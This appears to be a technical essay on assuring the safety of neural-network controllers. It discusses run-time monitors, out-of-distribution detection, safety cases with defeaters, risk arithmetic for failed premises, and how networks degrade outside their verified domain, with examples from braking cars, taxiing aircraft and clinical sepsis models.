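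The same approach would prevent the braking car's collision. Full braking slows the car by 6 metres per second squared, so at speed v it needs v²/12 metres to stop. Its margin at distance d from the obstacle is therefore d − v²/12. When the car approaches at 15 metres per second from 20 metres away, the margin is 1.25 metres, and it stays constant as long as the network brakes fully. Below 5 metres, the network's braking weakens and the margin shrinks. The margin reaches 1 metre when the car is 4 metres from the obstacle and moving at 6 metres per second. If a trusted controller applies full braking at that point, the car stops 1 metre short of the obstacle.

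A trusted controller that can always stop the car in time makes the car safe with any network, so the theorem that b ≥ 0.5 between 5 and 20 metres is not needed for safety. Safety depends instead on the brakes, the model of motion, and accurate measurements of distance and speed. A proof about the network is still useful, because a network that behaves well triggers fewer emergency stops.

Cima and colleagues doubt that run-time assurance can replace assurance of the network itself, and EASA did not recognise the 2017 standard as an acceptable way to show compliance. They object that stopping, though a simple fallback, can leave a vehicle on a motorway or runway in more danger than if it kept moving. They also argue that recognising danger can be as hard as the original task. To check a network that looks for other aircraft, a monitor would have to find those aircraft itself. Even a perfect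 monitor would not make the network do its job, and the effort might be better spent on improving the network.

These objections are weak where a trusted instrument measures what matters for safety, as an altimeter does on VISTA, but strong where safety depends on visual information. A satellite receiver can detect that a taxiing aircraft has left the centreline, but not that a fuel truck is parked on it. Detecting the truck depends on the camera and its network, so the monitor has to assess whether they are still reliable.

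### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Developers usually train such a monitor only on familiar inputs, because nobody can collect examples of everything unfamiliar. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this can work, and they extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as its training data grow, for every permitted kind of unfamiliar input.

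Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible if there are no restrictions on the inputs, because familiar and unfamiliar ones can overlap. It can still be impossible when they don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, in that case, detectors built from a standard type of network can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible pictures even at 8 by 16 pixels, so meeting it doesn't help someone who has to collect examples. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

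Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They study a simpler version in which the error is

(1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. They confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough. Suppose the braking car's training readings are 6.1, 9.4 and 14.2 metres. These fit a world in which every distance from 5 to 20 metres is familiar, but also one in which 12 metres never occurs. Further readings would shrink the gaps without closing them.

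Detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always some minimum distance apart. For example, if every unfamiliar reading is more than a metre from every familiar one, the monitor can accept any reading within a metre of a training reading and reject the rest. This monitor never misses an unfamiliar reading, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow.

The minimum distance is also a premise about the world, and it often fails on the road. Rain gets heavier by degrees, so no gap separates the heaviest rain in the training data from slightly heavier rain outside it. However, these impossibility results concern the worst case over many possible worlds. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may be easier than the worst case, so measured error rates matter more than these results for judging a particular monitor.

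### Misses and false alarms

Some of the most thorough tests of detectors come from medical imaging. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on three classifiers, one for dividing cells in tissue samples, one for instruments in gallbladder surgery, and one for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They ranked the detectors on images that resemble the familiar ones but cannot be expected to be handled by the classifier, such as images of a different type of tumour or of a stroke patient's brain.

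Four of the detectors show the range of results. The columns for tissue, surgery and brain give the percentage chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the average share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Missed |
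|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 92 | 97 | 99 | 12% |
| ViM (late-layer values and class scores) | 63 | 81 | 98 | 49% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 62 | 55 | 98 | 63% |
| Classifier's own confidence | 56 | 50 | 54 | 92% |

The classifier's own confidence is almost useless for detecting unfamiliar images, compared with a detector that flags 5% of images at random and so misses 95% of the unfamiliar ones. When the classifier labelled an image as a grasper, a common surgical instrument, its average confidence was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images from robotic operations on pigs.

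Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the best result may be misleading, because much of the detector's success came from detecting changes in image style, such as a different scanner. The detector separated the images almost perfectly when the tissue came from another species and was imaged with another scanner, but it did much worse on a different type of human cell imaged with the same scanner at the same institution. A hospital that adopts it could therefore get reliable alarms about new equipment and still miss a disease absent from the classifier's training data.

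Light surgical smoke was also hard to detect. It was often away from the instruments, and a classifier trained to recognise instruments may keep little information about the rest of the image, much as the Audi network discarded information about traffic in neighbouring lanes.

False alarm rates also vary from place to place. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) set each method's alarm threshold on one collection of scans, then applied it to healthy people from three other collections. These methods are designed to detect signs of disease rather than unfamiliar scans, but they depend on a threshold in the same way. Overall, they raised the fewest false alarms on scans like their training data and the most on scans from one collection made with weaker magnets. A threshold tuned at one hospital can therefore be wrong for another, so a monitor also has a limited operating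 domain.

If a car's camera takes 20 pictures per second, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar pictures raises one false alarm per second on average. The developer could make the monitor wait for five flags in a row, which takes at least 0.25 seconds. If errors in successive pictures were independent, false alarms would then occur about once in 47 hours. Under the same assumption, a detector that misses 49% of unfamiliar pictures would need 2.8 seconds on average to produce five flags in a row, and a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 70 metres in that time. The real figures could be better or much worse, because errors in successive pictures are not independent, as with a smear on the lens.

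*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method that monitors the errors in a car's predictions of how traffic will move and detects when their pattern changes. It evaluates detectors on the trade-off between the worst-case average delay in detecting a change and the average time between false alarms. These measures are more informative for a vehicle than an error rate per image, since a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late.

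### Whether the alarm comes in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when it enters a bank of fog. Its monitor, working as well as it can, raises the alarm after 0.25 seconds. The brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, then slow the car at 6 metres per second squared.

| Stage | Calculation | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fog | 25 × 0.25 | 6.25 |
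| Starting to brake | 25 × 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Braking to a stop | 25² / (2 × 6) | 52.1 |
| Total | | 65.8 |

If visibility in the fog is 50 metres, a stationary car 50 metres ahead could be invisible when the moving car enters. The alarm is correct, but the moving car hits the stationary one at about 13.8 metres per second (50 km/h). Even with no delay, it would need 52.1 metres to stop, so it would hit the stationary car at 5 metres per second.

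A better detector can't solve this. The car has to slow down before the fog, to at most 21.4 metres per second (77 km/h) with these delays. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback would still work if the premise failed now, as the VISTA system does when it simulates its backup manoeuvre. For visibility V and speed v, the condition is

0.55v + v²/12 ≤ V

and the car needs to measure V far enough ahead to slow down in time. This is feasible when fog thickens gradually. It is much harder when low sun blinds the camera as the car comes over a hill, because the last good picture may give no warning. Handing over to a person takes longer still, and every extra second costs another 25 metres.

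Monitors in cars on the road have had trouble with such conditions. Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone and has a monitor meant to detect when their view is impaired. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated the system, and its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

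The nine incidents do not give a miss rate for the monitor, because nobody has published how often it warned drivers in time. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, and according to the company's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

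## The view that a proof is one piece of evidence in a safety case

A developer who has proved a property of the braking network and added a monitor still has to convince someone that the car is safe enough to drive. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On this view, a proof supports one claim among several in that argument and doesn't guarantee safety by itself. The rest of the argument has to show why the proof's premises hold and what happens when they don't.

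### A small argument

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the top box contains the main claim, and a strategy breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Boxes at the side contain the assumptions and the context, such as a description of the system and its surroundings.

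A case for the braking car might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle. |
| Context | The road is dry and level. The obstacle comes into view 19.5 metres ahead, when the car is travelling at no more than 9 metres per second (32 km/h). |
| Strategy | Show that the network brakes hard enough, then calculate the stopping distance. |
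| Assumption | Inputs stay in the verified domain, from 5 to 20 metres. |
| Claim about the network | b is at least 0.5 for every reading from 5 to 20 metres. |
| Evidence | The verifier's proof |
| Claim about the brakes | When b is at least 0.5, the car slows by at least 3 metres per second squared. |
| Evidence | Brake tests on a dry road |

From 9 metres per second, the car needs at most 9² / (2 × 3) = 13.5 metres to stop, so it stops at least 6 metres short of the obstacle. A sensor accurate to half a metre then reads between 5.5 and 20 metres throughout, so the assumption holds. The context excludes the earlier crash, in which the car approached at 15 metres per second.

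### When the assumption fails

The car may still avoid a crash when an assumption fails. If a fault adds 5 metres to the sensor's readings, the first reading is 24.5 metres, which is outside the verified domain, but the network still brakes and the car stops in time. If the sensor is stuck at 60 metres, the car accelerates into the obstacle.

A reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that its evidence supports it, is called a *defeater*. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three kinds:

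- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the car hits an obstacle.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a bug in the verifier.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, so that the conclusion might be false even if everything offered in its support is true.

An input outside the verified domain is an undercutting defeater. The theorem is still true and the brake tests are still valid, but together they no longer show that the car will stop.

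*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats each step of a safety case as an implication, so a false condition doesn't prove the claim above it false. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The paper therefore uses three values, "true", "false" and "unsupported". When a condition fails, the claim above it becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top.

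In practice, an unsupported claim can be as serious as a false one. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent if the top claim is that the argument establishes safety. A regulator who approved the car because of the argument no longer has a reason for the approval, even though nobody has shown that the car is dangerous.

### How two methods handle doubts

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. It has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and each stage has a template argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

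In the verification template, a developer who has a proof must also justify that the proved property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and argue that the mathematical model represents the real network and its surroundings well enough. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign detector that meets its accuracy requirement as long as simulated fog stays below a level of 0.5. The developer can then argue that the detector is robust to fog, provided that real fog in normal operation is thinner than that, which a verifier can't establish because it depends on the weather.

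At the deployment stage, the developer logs assumptions about hardware, sensors, software and expected inputs. If the car's computer stores the network's weights less precisely than the development computer did, the developer repeats the verification on the car's computer. The template also includes a claim that the developer will acceptably manage any violation of the logged assumptions during operation.

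AMLAS calls for two kinds of monitoring to support that claim. Online monitoring checks the component's performance during use, and the system switches to another component or mode if performance falls short. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that cast doubt on the original safety requirements. For example, when hospitals began using an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis, its developers learned of an unforeseen hazard in which the system detects cancer correctly but marks too little of the tissue, so they re-examined their hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues still list it as an open question how to build monitoring that keeps verification evidence valid throughout a system's life.

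Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and colleagues use, sets a higher standard for the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, require the justification for deployment to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They warn that developers may be unable to find such a justification for a machine-learning component after it has been built, because the component lacks a designed structure to explain why it behaves well. The alternative is to build the rest of the system so that it relies very little on the component.

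In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the argument, and the affected claim counts as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt. Suppose a reviewer of the braking car writes, "A faulty sensor could give readings outside the verified domain." The developer has three options:

1. Refute the doubt, for example with evidence that the sensor cannot fail in this way.
2. Accept that the doubt is correct and change the argument or the car. Bloomfield and colleagues mention adding a runtime monitor as one such change.
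3. Accept the doubt as a *residual risk*, with a written explanation of why its likelihood and consequences are tolerable.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the third option with a system designed to survive two faults. Three faults might still occur, so the developer estimates how likely that is and how bad it would be. They consider it crucial that the developer accepts such a risk consciously and records it in the safety case.

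A serious doubt can't be accepted in this way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. If a significant doubt about that claim remains, the whole case fails. It is just as absolute to claim that a car's monitor detects every exit from the verified domain in time, and the measured miss rates of such monitors make that claim hard to defend.

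The developer can also have the car check the assumption directly. Proofs for complex inputs usually cover only small regions around individual examples, but *Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu, describes a way to obtain larger ones. A program groups similar examples that have the same correct answer, and a verifier finds how far from the centre of each group the network's answer stays the same. The car can store these regions and switch to the fallback whenever an input falls outside all of them. This makes the assumption true by design, but the fallback may have to take over often.

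If the assumption turns out to be false in service, AMLAS calls for the planned response and, where necessary, a new hazard analysis. In Assurance 2.0, developers are meant to resolve defeaters before deployment, so a new one effectively reopens the case. The top claim is unsupported until the developer refutes the defeater, fixes the problem or justifies the risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) mentions that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, helps developers notice such failures by attaching measurable safety indicators to parts of the case.

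### The arithmetic of a failed premise

Whether a residual risk is tolerable depends on its size. Let A mean that all the premises of the proof hold during an hour of operation, and let H mean that a hazard occurs in that hour. Then

P(H) = P(H given A) × P(A) + P(H given not A) × P(not A)

A perfect proof, one whose property rules out the hazard whenever the premises hold, sets the first term to zero. It does not change the second. Suppose the premises fail in one hour in 10,000, and a hazard then follows with probability 0.1. The result is

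P(H) = 0 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one hazard in 100,000 hours. If the developer adds a monitor that misses 1% of exits, and the fallback is perfect, the risk falls to 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The proof supplied the zero probability of a hazard when its premises hold, but not the other three numbers (0.0001, 0.1 and 0.01). It is still valuable because the premises hold 99.99% of the time. Without it, the developer would have to show by testing that hazards are extremely rare when the premises hold. It would take about 30 million hours of operation without a hazard to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

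The other numbers also require a lot of testing, even if nothing goes wrong:

| Claim | Smallest test that gives 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The premises fail in at most 1 hour in 10,000 | about 30,000 hours without a failure |
| A hazard follows at most 10% of exits | about 30 exits without a hazard |
| The monitor misses at most 1% of exits | about 300 exits, all detected |

If inputs leave the verified domain once per 10,000 hours, 300 exits would take three million hours to occur naturally. The developer could stage exits instead, but only of kinds that someone has thought of. Counting exits also requires an instrument that recognises them more reliably than the monitor under test.

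The figure of 10⁻⁷ also depends on the monitor detecting dangerous exits at least as well as harmless ones. If every exit it missed led to a hazard, the risk would be 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times higher.

An imperfect fallback makes false alarms dangerous too. Suppose one handover in 1,000 causes a hazard, and the monitor raises a false alarm every 47 hours, as in the earlier camera example. False alarms alone then cause about 2 × 10⁻⁵ hazards per hour, twice the risk with no monitor.

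Uncertainty about an assumption can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that the premises fail in one hour in 10,000, but thinks there is a 5% chance that they fail in one hour in 100. Without a monitor, the average risk is 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 10⁻³, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and most of that comes from the 5% chance that the higher failure rate is correct.

Assurance 2.0 combines such doubts by simply adding them. If there is 1% doubt about the proof and 5% about the assumption, the doubt about the claim they support is 6%. Bloomfield and colleagues use these figures to decide which parts of a case need more work, not whether the system is safe.

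### From a safety target to a network's error rate

Developers can also start with an acceptable risk and calculate how well the network has to perform. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The system is a backup to the pilot, who is the main protection. Pai uses the aircraft's safety targets to derive a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the average probability that the system fails to confirm a sign during a taxi operation.

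The system examines twelve camera images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses. The result reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would therefore be good enough.

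Developers can estimate the true miss rate from test images, though they can't measure it exactly. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images drawn from a representative distribution are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error.

The calculation assumes that the twelve images are independent, but they are successive views of the same sign. Pai acknowledges that they are not independent but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirements, as long as developers then verify the system on realistic image sequences.

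That verification has to include the limit for the whole system, because the system can exceed it even when the network meets the per-image limit. Suppose low sun makes the network miss every image on 1% of approaches, and on the others it misses 9.1% of images independently. Its average miss rate is 10%, so it meets the per-image limit, but the system fails on at least 1% of approaches, which is 50 times the system limit. To show directly with 95% confidence that the system meets its limit, a developer would need about 15,000 representative taxi runs past a sign without a failure.

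Pai also assumes that the camera works, that no data are corrupted and that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign. In the risk formula, these assumptions are part of A. His method limits the first term by measurement instead of proof, and the second term still needs a separate estimate. He also warns that the miss rate could change over time if the inputs do.

### The case for the hybrid ACAS Xu controller

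For a collision-avoidance system with a trusted lookup table, developers can replace some of these estimates with an exhaustive check. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* presents an assurance case (a category that includes safety cases) for the hybrid ACAS Xu controller. This controller, the original Safety Net, combines neural networks with stored corrections. Christensen and colleagues describe the case as a complete certification argument in GSN. It links evidence from development, including proofs and performance measurements, to the objectives of AS6983, a forthcoming aviation standard for machine learning.

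An obvious defeater is that the networks sometimes disagree with the table. The networks in the two best versions of the original design agreed with it about 95% of the time. The stored corrections remove this doubt completely within the checked domain, which is rarely possible in a safety case.

Other defeaters are reasons to doubt that matching the table will keep aircraft apart. The published check fixed both aircraft's speeds, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the table is right for the speeds that will occur in flight. It also needs an argument that the sensors report encounters between aircraft accurately.

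The published case is a proposal, and no regulator has accepted it as a finished argument. Its authors call it a "free interpretation" of the draft standard and warn that parts of the case may have to change when the final version appears.

### Confirmation bias and hidden assumptions

Critics object that people who build a safety case are looking for reasons to believe the system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto that introduced the method, accepts that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for existing beliefs. Outside reviewers can help, but they usually join only occasionally and late in development. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of what can happen when people concentrate on proving a claim. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* warns that developers may hide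 weaknesses to make a case look better, which turns it into a "paper exercise".

The notation can make a weak assumption easy to overlook. The braking car's safety case has the words "dry and level" in the context box. On ice, every reading could stay between 5 and 20 metres and the network could brake fully, but the car would still slide into the obstacle. A reviewer who checked only the proof, the brake tests and the stated assumption would find nothing wrong.

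AMLAS has a similar weakness. Paterson and colleagues say a developer may need a separate argument that the description of the operating environment is adequate, but they leave such arguments out of their template to keep it clear. In Assurance 2.0, an assumption counts as true once someone has labelled and justified it. The software can check that the argument fits together, but a person has to notice if the justification is poor.

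Those who use defeaters reply that developers should make looking for doubts part of their work. The Assurance 2.0 manifesto calls for developers to search for defeaters systematically and record them, much as safety engineers log hazards. It also describes a *countercase*, an argument that the system is unsafe. Someone assigned to write one for the braking car would have a reason to ask about ice. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends a separate argument about how much confidence the evidence deserves, according to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*.

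This reply is convincing only if people look for serious doubts. One proposed measure of confidence counts how many of the listed doubts, called defeaters, the developer has resolved. A developer who has resolved 9 out of 10 could add 90 trivial doubts, resolve them all and report 99 out of 100, while the one serious doubt remained. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the measure doesn't define how much confidence should increase with each resolved doubt.

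*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about defeaters that inflate confidence in this way and proposes a fuller record of each doubt, including the reasons for raising or dismissing it, how serious it could be, and the assumptions behind that judgement. For the braking car, the developer might dismiss the doubt about ice because the car will be sold only where roads never freeze. If the company later sells the car in Norway, reviewers can see from the recorded assumption that they need to consider ice again.

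## How networks behave outside the conditions they were checked on

The risk calculation for the braking car assumed that one in ten exits from the verified domain leads to a hazard. The real figure depends on how the network behaves outside that domain. A proof offers some reassurance about inputs just beyond the edge if the network's performance declines gradually, but none if it fails as soon as inputs leave the domain.

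### Straight lines and constant answers

A ReLU network is piecewise linear because its output changes linearly with its input as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The braking network has three linear pieces, which meet at 5 and 20 metres. Beyond 20 metres, it always follows b(d) = 2 − 0.05d, so it returns an unintended command of −8 at 200 metres.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that something similar happens in nearly every ReLU classifier. The network has a finite number of linear pieces, so an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. From there, each possible answer's score changes at a constant rate. Unless two scores change at exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit.

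When a network chooses between two answers with a gap of g between their scores, the usual formula for its confidence in the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). If the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.1 per metre, confidence is 73% after 10 metres, 99.3% after 50 and 99.995% after 100, even though the network has no data at any of these distances.

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues say it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. Developers can also change the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra answer and proves that this answer's score dominates the others far from the data.

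Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite pattern, in which a network's outputs usually moved closer to a constant as the inputs became less familiar. That constant was roughly the best answer one could give without seeing the input. They trained networks on images and text, then tested them on changed inputs, such as noisy pictures, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from other countries. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by how easily a simple classifier could learn to tell it apart from the training data.

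Kang and colleagues' explanation is that each layer responds mainly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar picture matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed constants determine most of the output. They prove a version of this for simplified deep networks with two possible answers and inputs of limited size. Their result is compatible with that of Hein and colleagues, who study inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues study unfamiliar pictures whose pixels stay within the normal range.

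There are exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool the network pushed its outputs further from the constant. Blurring faces moved an age-estimation network's predictions towards the constant, but speckled noise raised them, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

The constant output that a network tends to drift towards on unfamiliar inputs is cautious only if training makes it so. In one experiment, a network scored 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always guessing the same one scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. A network that had learned to predict these scores therefore abstained more often as the pictures became stranger, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. By the same reasoning, a steering network trained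 to minimise its squared error would drift towards the average steering angle in its data. On most roads that is roughly straight ahead, which is dangerous on a bend.

### A limit on the rate of change

A developer can extend a guarantee past the edge of the box by proving how fast the output can change. A function f has *Lipschitz constant* L if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. The braking network is steepest below 5 metres, where b changes by 0.5 per metre, so L = 0.5. At both edges of the box b is 1, and the property requires only 0.5. The property must therefore hold for at least (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 metre beyond each edge, from 4 to 21 metres. This is exact at the lower end, since b(4) = 0.5, but pessimistic at the upper end, where the property really holds up to 30 metres.

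The constant L must also be valid outside the box. Inside the box, b never changes, so a developer who measured L only there would get zero and wrongly conclude that the car brakes fully at every distance.

A Lipschitz constant also limits only how much the output can change for a given change in the input, and safety sometimes requires a large change in output. When a child steps into the road far ahead, few pixels change but the right answer changes completely, and a network with a very small constant could not change its output enough.

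*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same idea to average error, which in new conditions is at most the old average plus a sensitivity constant times the distance between the old and new inputs. If the old average is 0.05, the constant 0.2 and the distance 0.5, the new average is at most 0.15. The result assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, and that someone knows the distance or an upper limit on it. For example, a carmaker would have to know how far next winter's pictures could be from last summer's.

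### Driving in fog, dust and darkness

To see how quickly performance falls, researchers need the same scenes at several levels of difficulty. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) used a driving simulator to produce each scene in clear air and in three densities of fog. They trained one vehicle detector on clear pictures and another for each fog density, and tested on 7,188 pictures per density. The score in the table combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

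| Visibility | Score, trained on clear pictures | Vehicles found, trained on clear pictures | Score, trained on that fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | 62% | – |
| 165 metres | 0.561 | 56% | 0.693 |
| 100 metres | 0.459 | 44% | 0.716 |
| 50 metres | 0.272 | 25% | 0.647 |

The score of the detector trained on clear weather falls gradually, almost in proportion to fog density, which is inversely proportional to visibility. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), also based on simulation, reports a steady decline as fog thickens. It finds that fog and the height of the sun matter most among the weather settings.

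But these are averages over thousands of vehicles, while the car behind needs its detector to find the one lorry ahead. The average can fall smoothly even when the detector loses many of the individual vehicles suddenly.

The size of the decline also depends on the network's design. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) tested several designs that label each part of a picture on images from a real off-road track. Their scores fell by about 1 to 6 percentage points in darkness, and by about 9 to 21 in darkness with dust.

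Even when a network's error grows smoothly, the vehicle can fail suddenly. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, calculate how much steering error a simulated car can tolerate at 20 miles per hour. A centred car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. In their model, an error that lasts for time T moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

where v is the speed, Δδ the steering error in radians and L, here, the distance between the axles. They fitted T to the behaviour of their cars, and their numbers imply about 1.85 seconds. An error of 0.84 degrees then uses up the whole margin. A car with an error of 0.8 degrees stays in its lane, and one with an error of 0.9 degrees leaves it.

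The most severe weather does not always affect a network most. Ghalan and colleagues rendered each view in clear conditions and again in fog, at night or in low sun, then blended the two pictures in every proportion. A verifier calculated how far the steering could drift over the whole range. In one case the drift was largest at an intermediate blend, so the network would have passed checks on the two original pictures but did not pass the full calculation. They call their evidence of failures between test cases preliminary, and an even blend of a clear and a foggy picture may not look like thin fog. The result is still a reason to test at many severities. *CNS-Bench* (2025) does this for more than 40 image classifiers to find the point at which each one fails.

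### Runways and taxiways

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few aviation studies that deliberately cover conditions outside a stated domain. Its runway detector is meant for aircraft inside an approach cone, between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway, with limits on the aircraft's position and angles. The study also includes labelled runways from a band just outside the cone, where at least one value exceeds its normal limit but none exceeds twice that limit.

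A detector trained only on runways inside the cone scored 0.967 there, but found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the outer band, or 57%. A second detector, trained on both groups, found 7,808, or 95%. The 57% figure probably exaggerates the natural decline, because the first detector's training treated runways in the outer band as background, so it partly learned to ignore them. Any developer who trains strictly to a written domain runs this risk, since the aircraft may drift slightly outside the domain and still need the runway.

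A change in how the pictures looked hurt performance more than the geometry alone might suggest. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on pictures from five sources (three collections of satellite images and two flight simulators) and tested them at airports absent from the training data. The detector trained only on pictures from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the others. Detectors trained on two similar satellite sources worked reasonably well on each other's pictures. The taxiing proof by Katz and colleagues also relied on X-Plane pictures, from a single runway. It covers a different network, so these results don't show that the taxiing network would fail elsewhere, but success in one simulator is clearly weak evidence of success in another, let alone with a real camera.

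*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) calculated the starting positions from which TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing network, steers an aircraft off the runway. From the same position, the aircraft could taxi safely at one time of day and leave the runway at another, when the lighting was different. In a closed loop, the outcome can therefore change from safe to unsafe even if the network's average error changes only moderately.

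Other evidence is limited. In *Bayesian Data Augmentation and Training for Perception DNN in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2024), a simulated aircraft landed successfully from seven of ten starting positions in clear conditions, by day or night, and from five on rainy nights. That difference could easily be chance. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses only data collected between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. and leaves other lighting and weather to future work.

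### Hospitals that supplied no training data

Medicine has more measurements of networks in real use. They rarely show a smooth decline in performance, because a new hospital differs from the old one in many ways at once.

The best-known case is the software company Epic's warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version. Outside researchers measured the probability that it scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without sepsis, where guessing gives 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, their results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that results across several of Epic's tools were likewise lower and more variable than the company had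 reported.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, and at two of the four systems it scored above that range.

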